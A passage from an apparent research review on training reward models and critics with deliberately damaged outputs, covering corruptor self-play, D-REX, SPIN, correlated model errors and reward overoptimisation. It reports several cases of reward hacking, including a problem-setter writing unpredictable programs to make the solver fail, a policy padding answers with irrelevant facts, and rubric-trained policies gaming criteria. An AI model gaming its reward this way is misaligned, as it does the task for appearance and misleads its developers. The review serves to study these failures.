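A corruptor with less freedom could still concentrate on one narrow kind of difficulty. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where adding digits always makes a problem harder. The corruptor could also chain several moderately difficult tasks together and require the repairer to solve them all. If the repairer solves each task 70% of the time, it solves a chain of four 24% of the time. If the repairer improves to 90% per task, the corruptor can bring the solve rate back down to 25% with a chain of 13. The repairer learns something at first, but the corruptor never has to introduce a new kind of problem.

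The researchers' remedies are to base the bugs on a large and varied collection of real projects, and to stop self-play before the corruptor moves far from its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's English without continued exposure to human language, since two copies of a model could develop a way of communicating that works only for them. If the corruptor becomes harmful once it is good enough at self-play, a developer can't just keep training and expect continued progress.

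### Have later experiments seen these failures?

Several experiments from 2026 found corruptors or problem-setters drifting in the predicted directions, though none describes one that deliberately built in random failure.

The closest case is in *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026). One role, the problem-setter, wrote short Python programs, and the other, the solver, predicted their output. Normally, a program entered the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without this filter, the data filled with programs whose output depended on things like Python's randomised ordering. The model's accuracy fell from about 14% before training to below 1%, even when it was rewarded for matching the program's actual output. The problem-setter had a strong incentive to write unpredictable programs, because its reward was the solver's failure rate. Wei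 and colleagues' penalty for bugs that nobody can fix would have removed some of that incentive, but the problem-setter would still have been rewarded for programs whose output the solver could predict a quarter of the time.

Bailey and colleagues found narrowing of the kind Wei and colleagues describe. Their solver proved theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. The problem-setter received a higher reward for theorems that were difficult but provable. Over a long run, more than 80% of its theorems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B", often long and convoluted, and the theorems stopped helping the solver with the problems it was meant to learn. The proof checker worked perfectly, but it didn't assess whether a theorem was worth proving.

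To fix this, they had a third copy of the model score each theorem for clarity and relevance to an unsolved problem. The solver then reached an estimated long-run success rate 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This brings back a judge, though judging whether a problem is natural may be much easier than judging a proof. The scoring also relied on some human judgment, because the researchers wrote its instructions after reading the problems from a long trial run and identifying their flaws.

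R-Zero, a self-play method with no external check on answers, also produces a narrower range of questions over time. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the method typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, because questions that look varied increasingly rely on the same patterns. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the problem-setter stagnates early in training.

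#### Bugs that are hard but unrealistic

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, tested whether a model that learns to repair its own bugs also gets better at repairing others. A 7-billion-parameter model planted bugs in short Python programs and learned to repair them. Its performance on realistic bugs improved at first and then declined, with the largest decline on bugs that people had written or edited. The tests could confirm that a planted bug broke the program, but not that it resembled a mistake anyone would make.

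The researchers then gave the model 900 reference bugs. They mixed these into the repair training and rewarded the corruptor for making similar edits. The table shows the share of 127 bugs from each source that each of the two versions repaired.

| Source of the bug | Ordinary self-play | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| People damaging a correct program | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People editing a model's faulty program | 31.5% | 37.0% |
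| Mistakes by gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Mistakes by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

All four sources use the same programming tasks. Choi and colleagues group the bugs by whether a person or a model wrote them, but the split between planted and natural errors is at least as striking. The bugs in the first row are planted, and the model repaired nearly two-thirds of them. The third and fourth rows contain natural errors that models made while trying to solve the task, and after ordinary self-play the model still couldn't fix about nine in ten of them.

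The last source is especially informative because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is the model the researchers started from. After learning to repair its own planted bugs, it fixed only 11 of the 127 mistakes (8.7%) that the original model had made naturally. With reference bugs, it fixed 27 (21.3%). The references came from the same four sources as the test, including errors by the same models, so some of this gain probably comes from practice on similar mistakes. References from people alone raised the average to 34.4%, but raised the score on Qwen's mistakes only to 11.8%.

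#### Bugs that are too hard to learn from

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, built their own version of Self-play SWE-RL, using a different 30-billion-parameter model and 101 starting issues. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose only from 27.7% to 29.1%, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. This suggests that the gains from Self-play SWE-RL depend on scale or on the starting model, but it doesn't refute the original result, because their version was much smaller than Meta's.

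They also found a likely cause. In a sample of 63 bugs with four repair attempts each, all the attempts failed on 47 and all succeeded on three. Only 13 bugs, about 21%, produced the mixture of successes and failures that GRPO needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixture in n attempts is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

A bug with a 5% solve rate has a 19% chance of being solved at least once in four attempts and a 34% chance in eight. More attempts would therefore help, but they would use more compute.

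Liang and colleagues instead had a stronger model try to fix the 47 bugs that the policy could not, and it repaired 17 of them at least once. The policy learned from reliable repairs of this kind, then practised on bugs it could now sometimes fix, and its score rose to 31.7%. This is useful for training a smaller model, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use.

### What does the external check contribute?

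Without an external check, an adaptive corruptor can produce worse labels than a fixed one. Suppose the adaptive corruptor makes 1,000 changes, of which 950 do damage and 50 are harmless. The critic misses 10% of the damaging changes and accepts 90% of the harmless ones, so it accepts 95 damaging changes and 45 harmless ones. If a developer labels all 140 as missed errors, 32% of those labels are wrong, although only 5% of the original changes were harmless.

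A better critic makes this worse. If it misses only 2% of the damage, 19 real errors get past it along with the same 45 harmless edits, so 70% of the labels are wrong. Training on them would teach the critic to reject good work. A corruptor trained on its wins would also make more harmless edits, as happened when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for them.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) used a corruptor to find mistakes in a reward model for harmless and helpful responses. The corruptor was a policy trained on reversed preferences to give bad responses, with its choice of words steered towards responses that the reward model scored highly. When a supposedly bad response outscored a good one, Pathmanathan and Huang added the pair to the training data, at the risk of mislabelling a response that was actually good. The new reward model was on average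 more robust to changes such as padding and misspelled harmful words, and about as accurate on ordinary pairs. The corruptor was probably reliable enough because a policy trained to be harmful usually is harmful, and they ran the process only once, on 5% of the training pairs. They suggest having people label the new examples to make the method more reliable.

The other systems avoid the problem by using an external check to decide which changes count, but the checks establish different things.

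| System | External check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier games | Known answers | The solution reaches a wrong answer | Where the flaw is |
| Self-Play Critic | Known answers, reached by the solver | The changed step stops the solver from succeeding | Whether the step is wrong or only confusing |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Running tests | The bug breaks something, and the repair restores it | Whether the bug resembles a natural one |
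| Bailey and colleagues' theorem proving | Lean's proof checker | The proof is valid | Whether the theorem is worth proving |

None of these checks makes the errors realistic. The realism came from human-labelled steps in Self-Play Critic, real projects in Self-play SWE-RL, and reference bugs in Choi and colleagues' method.

In Pu and colleagues' experiment, with their filter on the programs, a solver rewarded for giving the actual output reached 71% accuracy, and one rewarded only for agreeing with its own other answers reached 67%. Without the filter, both fell below 1%. Checking the problems mattered far more than checking the answers, at least for predicting the output of short programs. If this holds more widely, a developer who can check only some of the training process should start with the corruptor's work.

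## Does the signal last once the model surpasses its evaluators?

A model can become better than every clean output it learned from. Researchers have shown this in video games, simulated robots and language models, but always with models they could still evaluate. It is less clear who could supply correct labels once nobody can judge the clean outputs. A reward model might rank a brilliant proof above all its training examples, but that ability doesn't help if whoever corrupted the examples mistook improvements for damage.

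### Outperforming the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced a method called D-REX that learns from mediocre examples of a task. For Atari video games, it works as follows:

1. The researchers take ten recordings of a mediocre player, the demonstrator, and train a policy to copy its actions.
2. The copied policy plays the game while a program replaces a share of its actions with random ones. There are five noise levels, from 2% to 100%, with 20 games at each.
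3. The researchers pair clips from different noise levels and label the clip with less noise as better, without looking at the game's score.
4. A reward model learns from 40,000 such pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. It scores each moment of play and adds up the scores for a clip.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to earn as much of this learned reward as possible.

The noise damages the policy's behaviour instead of a finished output, but the label still comes from knowing how much damage was done.

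The table compares the results with the demonstrator's best game. The last column shows a policy that earned a fixed reward for every moment it stayed alive.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
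| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Pong, and in two simulated robot tasks. In Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. An agent rewarded only for survival beat the best demonstration in three games, so some of D-REX's success in those games may have come from learning to stay alive. That can't explain its success in Enduro or Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing.

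These were favourable conditions. The demonstrator was a partly trained program, chosen because it played well below the level of a fully trained one. Brown and colleagues used the true score to pick the best of three training runs to report, which a developer without an evaluator couldn't do. They also added recordings of a player doing nothing, ranked below all the others. Without these, some policies stayed at the start screen, collecting a small reward for staying alive.

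### Why the score can keep rising

In Breakout, the player destroys bricks with a ball. Play with less noise leaves fewer bricks, so a reward model can learn that fewer bricks are better. It will then give a higher score to a screen with fewer bricks than the demonstrator ever left. When Brown and colleagues tested their reward models on recordings of better players, the predicted and true scores were fairly strongly correlated in most tasks.

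Such extrapolation isn't guaranteed, even for an ideal scorer that learns exactly how much more common an output is among clean outputs than damaged ones. Suppose the quality x of clean outputs follows a bell curve with mean 1, and that of damaged outputs a bell curve with mean 0. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the ideal score is x − 1/2, which rises without limit. But if the clean outputs vary only half as much, it is

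log 2 − 2(x − 1)² + x²/2

This score peaks at a quality of 1.33 and then falls. An output of quality 3 scores −2.8, lower than the −1.3 of a typical damaged output. Outputs that good are very rare in both groups, but they are more likely to come from the damaged group because its quality varies more, so exceptional quality counts as evidence of damage. Real reward models have little or no data in this range, and their scores there depend on which pattern they happened to learn.

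Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which the new policy must beat the demonstrator:

J(best) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

Here J is a policy's expected total reward, with rewards t steps in the future multiplied by γ^t, and J(best) is that total for the best possible policy. The reward model's largest error at any moment is e, and d measures how far the situations the new policy encounters differ from those the best policy encounters. If γ is 0.99 and e is 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator has to fall short of the best policy by more than 2 + d.

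The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It suggests that the better the demonstrator, the more accurate the reward model must be, because there is less room to improve on it. The condition also depends on the reward model's worst error in any situation, including those the demonstrator never reached, and nobody can measure that error without already knowing the true reward.

### Does more damage always mean lower quality?

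D-REX assumes that play gets steadily worse as noise increases. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that this may not hold in more complex domains, but they don't test the objection. Brown and colleagues had already found a mild exception. In most Atari games, a copied policy with no noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for instance, it might never launch a new ball after losing one. A few random actions got it moving again, so Brown and colleagues set the lowest noise level at 2% instead of zero.

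A formula from Brown and colleagues' appendix shows when noise does harm. Suppose there are A possible actions, only one of which is right, and the copied policy chooses it with probability β. If a share ε of the actions is random, the chance of a wrong action is

(1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(1 − 1/A)

The chance of a wrong action increases with the noise level ε only if the policy's chance of acting correctly, β, is greater than 1/A, the chance of guessing correctly among A actions. With four actions and a β of 60%, going from no noise to full noise raises the chance of a wrong action from 40% to 75%. If the policy is right only 10% of the time, the same change lowers it from 90% to 75%. Random changes therefore tend to improve behaviour wherever the policy is systematically wrong.

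Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, measured the effect of noise in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. Performance fell as noise increased, closely following an S-shaped curve whose exact shape varied by task. However, they started from well-trained policies, which should have few of the blind spots that make noise helpful.

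D-REX ignores the shape of the curve because it uses only the order of the noise levels. With three recordings, its loss puts the middle score halfway between the other two, whether the middle recording had 1% noise or 50%. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay instead fitted the curve and trained the reward model to match it. In three robot tasks, their policies earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the demonstrations' average reward, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. They also changed how they generated the noisy recordings, so the curve accounts for only part of the gain.

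### Why SPIN stops at its data

The training signal can disappear in SPIN, the method that assumes human answers are better than the policy's. In each round, the policy answers requests from a fixed collection and then learns to prefer the collection's answers to its own. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* that under ideal conditions training stops when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the collection's. The two answers in each comparison are then equally good on average, so the policy has nothing left to learn from comparing them.

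If p(y) is the policy's probability of giving answer y and p_data(y) is the collection's, the ideal next policy is proportional to

p(y) × [p_data(y)/p(y)]^(1/λ)

where a larger λ makes each step more cautious. Suppose the collection gives the right date for Waterloo 90% of the time and the policy 60%. With λ = 2, the policy's accuracy rises to 79%, 85% and 88% in successive rounds and approaches 90%. With λ = 1/2, it jumps to 98% in the first round, but the second returns it to 60%. The policy had become more accurate than the collection, yet the labels still said that the collection's answers were better.

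In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about 1.0 together. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed collection of human answers imposes a ceiling. In this case an OpenAI chatbot had produced the dialogues, so its answers set the ceiling.

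Pan and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated four-legged robot. Their method keeps updating its scorer and relabelling the demonstrations as the policy improves. When they removed the rule that stops the relabelling early, the policy's average reward fell from about 6,080 to 2,130. They explain that the policy's nearly optimal behaviour caused the scorer to mislabel more of the data.

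D-REX trains a reward model to distinguish lightly damaged play from heavily damaged play, and the policy can follow that difference beyond the demonstrator. SPIN always labels the policy's own answers as rejected, so the labels become wrong as soon as those answers are better than the ones in the collection. D-REX avoids this ceiling because it never uses the new policy's behaviour as the rejected side of a comparison.

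A developer can also keep damaging the policy's current outputs, as Self-play SWE-RL does with code. The developer then compares each original only with its own damaged copy, so the label can stay correct no matter how good the policy becomes.

Language models can also extend a difference beyond the examples they were trained on. One experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* treated answers with more bold headings as better. The model initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer three headings to two taught it that more were better but set no limit, and the average rose to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading.

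The gain in general ability was much smaller when an 8-billion-parameter model learned to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7. The paper suggests that targeted damage could supply such pairs, and that pairs of human-level outputs might help train superhuman models, but leaves both ideas to future work.

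### Who can damage an output that nobody can judge?

Suppose a policy writes a climate simulation so complex that no available expert can assess it. A student who barely understands the program could still reverse a sign in one of its equations. By Fisher's model, the better the simulation, the more likely this change is to make it worse. But a strong policy would rarely make such an obvious error, so a critic would learn little from seeing it. The student also can't plant errors in parts they don't understand, and the policy's own errors are probably in those harder parts. BugLab's detectors, which were trained on simple edits, missed most real bugs.

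The policy itself could plant a subtler flaw, such as removing an interaction between clouds and temperature that matters only in rare conditions, but to do this on purpose it has to recognise the change as a flaw. Training on such errors could make the policy apply its knowledge more consistently, but it offers no obvious way to correct a false belief. Choi and colleagues' model, for example, learned to repair bugs it had planted but still couldn't fix most of its original natural mistakes.

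A corruptor with an external check can test for damage instead of relying on anyone's beliefs. It could run both versions of the simulation and check whether they conserve energy. If only the original does, the change did damage. The corruptor can also try changes whose effects it can't predict and keep those that make the simulation fail the test, which may reveal flaws the policy would not have recognised.

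A check that a simulation conserves energy doesn't have to judge the whole simulation, which can pass and still be wrong in other ways. Partial checks like this are especially useful for outputs beyond anyone's judgment, because they can confirm some kinds of damage even when there is no way to confirm that the original is right. They can't detect other kinds of damage.

### When the corruptor shares the policy's false belief

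Without an external check, the worst case is a factual error that the policy and the corruptor have both learned. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure, but both models have learned that it lowers blood pressure. The policy makes this false claim in 95% of its reports. When the corruptor reverses the claim to plant an error, the claim becomes true, but the training data label it as damaged.

If the corruptor reverses the claim in every report, 95% of the pairs favour the false version. By the margin formula, the reward model learns to score the false version log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, above the true one. A corruptor that reversed only the claims it classified as true would leave the true claims unchanged, because it would classify them as false, and the labels would then be even more one-sided.

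Reinforcement learning usually rewards high scores and penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. If λ is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(score gap/λ). The policy starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the falsehood. With λ = 1, training multiplies these odds by 19, to 361 to 1, so the truth goes from appearing in one report in 20 to one in 362. A critic trained on the same pairs would learn to flag the truth as an error, and a policy trained to repair the damage would practise restoring the falsehood.

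A more capable corruptor can make this worse. If the shared mistake is about a date, a random change will rarely produce the correct date. A corruptor that selects the most convincing error might often choose the correct date, because it would rate that date as a very plausible mistake.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proves a related result for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. A student learns to prefer a better teacher's answers to a worse teacher's, much as a policy learns to prefer clean outputs to damaged ones. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its quality is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one. For a student of quality α, and teachers of quality α₁ (better) and α₂ (worse), the main condition for improvement is

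(α₁ − α₂)(1 − α²) > α × overlap

The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own error. The student's error has length √(1 − α²). If the difference between the teachers' errors has length 1, the overlap is therefore c√(1 − α²), where c is the cosine of the angle between them. The condition then becomes

c < (α₁ − α₂)√(1 − α²)/α

The table shows the limit on c when the better teacher's quality is 0.2 higher than the worse one's.

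| Student's accuracy | Student's quality (α) | Limit on c |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

A stronger student tolerates much less alignment, because it has less to gain. The paper argues that this is rarely a problem in high dimensions, where unrelated errors are almost at right angles. But language models' errors may be related.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

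Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each 90% accurate on ten-option questions should agree about 81% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. If they agree 90% of the time instead, their similarity is about 0.47. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues grouped models by accuracy, compared those from different developers, and found that models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other.

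They also found that strong models trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two models were less similar, even after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This is a correlation, and the experiment didn't involve damaged outputs, but it suggests that a corruptor with different weaknesses from the policy's would be more useful than a near copy of the policy.

Choosing a model from another company may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of accurate models were especially likely to make the same mistakes. On one set of tests, two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

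Using many models may not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A corruptor that relied on the majority view would share many of these mistakes.

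*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers, each with high confidence. All four models were wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions. The sample was small, and not every comparison was statistically significant.

Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how much models' errors overlap, because each question offers only a few wrong answers and one of them is often tempting. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to share errors, because they would all give the right answer and have it marked wrong.

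A developer could directly measure the overlap between a policy and a possible corruptor. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable measure as how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. But the measure requires questions with known answers, and the overlap could be different on questions that nobody can answer.

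### Conditions for a lasting signal

These results and arguments suggest six conditions. Where researchers have tested them, they used tasks that they could still score.

- **More damage has to mean lower quality.** Brown and colleagues tested this in nine games and robot tasks and found an almost steady decline. The claim that damage helps where a policy is systematically wrong rests mainly on a calculation.
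- **The scorer has to remain accurate beyond the best clean output.** D-REX passed this test in eight of nine tasks. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested a similar effect in language models, but with weaker models' answers instead of deliberate damage.
- **The clean outputs have to leave room for improvement.** Brown and colleagues prove that enough room guarantees success, but nobody has a way to measure how much remains above a policy that no one can evaluate.
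- **The comparisons have to keep up with the policy.** SPIN's proof and its shrinking gains show how a fixed target limits progress. Self-play SWE-RL supports the use of fresh damage in code, where tests can confirm it. For work without such tests, this is still an argument.
- **The corruptor must not share the policy's false beliefs.** This is an argument too. Goel and colleagues measured shared mistakes in answering questions, not in planting errors.
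- **Where they might share beliefs, an external check has to confirm the damage.** Pu and colleagues tested the value of checking in short programs, where accuracy collapsed without a filter on the problem-setter's work. The case for partial checks, such as conservation of energy in a simulation, is untested.

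## How can the signal fail without anyone noticing?

A silent failure occurs when a reward model or critic keeps doing well on newly damaged outputs but ranks the policy's real outputs wrongly. With damaged outputs, the usual test on held-out examples can't reveal this failure, because the same corruptor made both the training and test examples. If the corruptor's edits leave a recognisable trace, the test examples contain that trace too. If the corruptor never leaves a step out of an argument, no test example has a missing step. If it shares a false belief with the policy, the test counts the mistaken label as correct.

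In an experiment by Li and colleagues, the usual test revealed little. They trained heads with 540 combinations of settings, and every head recognised at least 99.5% of new altered captions. Using other data to choose among these heads changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 percentage points. Yet heads trained on altered captions couldn't pick out the policy's most truthful captions.

### Traces left by the corruptor

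Researchers met this problem earlier in natural language inference. A model reads a sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or must be false. To build a dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Writing the false hypothesis is much like damaging an output, because the worker starts from a correct description and writes something that conflicts with it.

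In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. It could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had fallen into habits. To contradict a premise, they often used a word like "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a true hypothesis, they often replaced a specific word like "dog" with a general one like "animal".

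Three models that read both sentences scored 85% to 87% on the ordinary test set, but only 69% to 73% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Some of those examples may just be harder. But the same patterns appeared in the training and test sets, so the problem didn't show in the ordinary score. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main clues that a hypothesis-only model uses to recognise contradictions.

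*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in data much closer to damaged outputs. It examined tests in which a model sees an image and chooses between its true caption and an altered copy. Simple programs had made the copies by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, or by adding a negation. Many copies were ungrammatical or absurd, such as one about olives "inside a plate". Two models that never saw the images, one rating plausibility and one checking grammar, beat the best of 17 image-reading CLIP models on nine of the ten tasks.

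The researchers then built a better test, also called SugarCrepe. ChatGPT wrote fluent false captions, and people removed any that were still true of the image. The researchers kept a subset in which the plausibility and grammar models favoured the false caption as often as the true one, so both models scored about 50%.

The old and new tests showed what a CLIP model learns from damaged captions. Each row of the table shows a model trained on one kind of damage.

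| Damage used in training | Program-made replacements | Program-made swaps | Program-made negations | SugarCrepe replacements | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 69% | 61% | 85% | 71% |
| Replacements | 95% | 90% | 85% | 88% | 75% |
| Swaps | 83% | 94% | 78% | 86% | 76% |
| Negations | 77% | 69% | 99.5% | 85% | 70% |

The model trained on negations recognised new ones almost perfectly but gained essentially nothing elsewhere. It had probably learned to reject captions containing "no" or "not".

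The model trained on replacements got 90% of the program-made swaps right, but only 75% of SugarCrepe's fluent swaps, four points better than with no damage in training. The programs that made the replacements and swaps both produced clumsy text, so the model could use clumsiness as a clue for both. Its 90% score may therefore not reflect a skill that carries over to a new kind of damage.

Testing a reward model on outputs damaged by a second corruptor is useful only if that corruptor leaves different traces from the first. Two language models may leave traces that are too similar. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on text by one language model and found that they worked much better on text by other language models than on SNLI's human-written text. If a reward model learned from a language model's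 edits, a person's edits would test it more independently.

Deleting the examples that give the answer away may not help. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign that the hypothesis was not a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels. A corruptor could apply the same idea by also making harmless edits in the same style, so that the style no longer predicts the label.

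### Hiding part of the input

A developer can look for traces of the damage by hiding the information that the label depends on and training a classifier on the rest. With image captions, the developer hides the picture. "A red fence" and "a blue fence" are then about equally believable, so a classifier that tells altered captions from real ones much more than half the time must be using something other than whether the caption matches the picture.

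The classifier needs training because, without it, a model can use only the clues it has already learned to use. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divided a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, training raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7, partly because the answer to more than half of the counting questions was 2. Before training, the model had similarly low scores on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) and on another benchmark, MMStar (24.2). Training added 13.6 points to the first score but only 5.4 to the second, so a test without training would have missed most of the difference between them.

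The result is harder to interpret for an essay, because even with the question hidden, a classifier that knows some history can legitimately spot a wrong date for Waterloo. A developer could instead use a classifier that only counts words, but it would miss subtler traces.

Hiding the question can also show whether a reward model checks that an answer is relevant. Xu, Dong and colleagues tried this with reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025). Across four benchmarks, a policy averaged 64.4% without selection and 66.5% when a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions. When the reward model couldn't see the question, the average was still 66.1%.

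A solution often reveals what the question was, so that result doesn't necessarily mean the reward model ignores the question. Xu and colleagues also tested reward models with the wrong questions. For a weaker policy, choosing the best of eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2% with the right questions, but lowered it to 24.0% with the wrong ones, so that reward model detected a mismatch. A reward model trained only on small edits might not detect one, because an edited solution still addresses the original question.

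### Flaws that nobody planted

Suppose 20% of a policy's reports on a drug leave out a serious side effect, and the corruptor only changes facts. About 20% of the damaged copies leave it out too. Because the omission is equally common in both groups, it has no effect on the ideal score, and accuracy on new damaged reports can still be perfect.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a reward with such a gap. The reward was the share of the model's factual claims that web searches supported. It didn't come from damaged outputs, but a reward model trained only on planted falsehoods could have the same gap. GPT-4o compared the trained model's responses with those of the original model.

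| What the reward measured | Claims that were supported | Supported claims per response | Responses preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second and third rows look like progress except in the last column. The policy had learned to add true statements that were barely related to the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a judge, a language model that compared each response with a reference response.

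Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found nearly the opposite gap. They trained policies with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding something. Three leading models then compared a trained policy's medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

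The same judges gave both verdicts, so the main problem was the list, not the judges' ability to apply it. A corruptor also works from a list of flaws, even if nobody has written it down. A developer can test for known gaps by deleting an important paragraph, adding irrelevant facts or substituting a good answer to a different question, then checking that the score falls. To find gaps nobody has thought of, someone has to compare whole outputs without a list.

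### How choosing the best output can make things worse

A flaw that the reward model can't detect may be rare in the policy's ordinary outputs but become common once a developer selects for high scores. Suppose that 60% of the reports on a drug contain a false statement, 30% are accurate and complete, and 10% are accurate but omit a serious side effect. A reward model trained on planted falsehoods gives the false reports the lowest scores. It also subtracts a little for each statement it can't confirm, so the reports that omit the side effect score highest, slightly above the complete ones.

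The developer generates N reports and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept report contains a false statement only if all N do, which has probability 0.6^N. It omits the side effect if at least one of the N does, which has probability 1 − 0.9^N. It is good with the remaining probability, 0.9^N − 0.6^N.

| Reports generated (N) | Chosen report has a false statement | Chosen report omits the side effect | Chosen report is good |
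|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 13% | 34% | 53% |
| 16 | less than 0.1% | 81% | 19% |
| 64 | almost 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Choosing from four reports does help, but choosing from 16 is worse than not choosing at all. The average score rises and false statements become rarer throughout, so a developer who tracked only those two numbers would see steady progress.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Because human labels were expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label pairs of a policy's outputs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised the policy's outputs against the smaller models. The large model's scores for these outputs first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* defines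 overoptimisation as the stage at which increasing the reward used for optimisation lowers the true reward.

For choosing the best of n outputs, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward changes by about

d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d² = log n − (n − 1)/n measures how far selection moves the outputs from the policy's usual ones. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If the best n is 16, for example, the whole gain is gone by about n = 4,200. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

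Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping training early. Random noise in the scores doesn't explain the fall in quality, because if a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, quality still rises with the score, only more slowly.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal losses on held-out pairs were equally robust to optimisation. Their held-out pairs were the policy's own outputs, so this finding gives no reassurance about reward models tested on held-out pairs from a corruptor.

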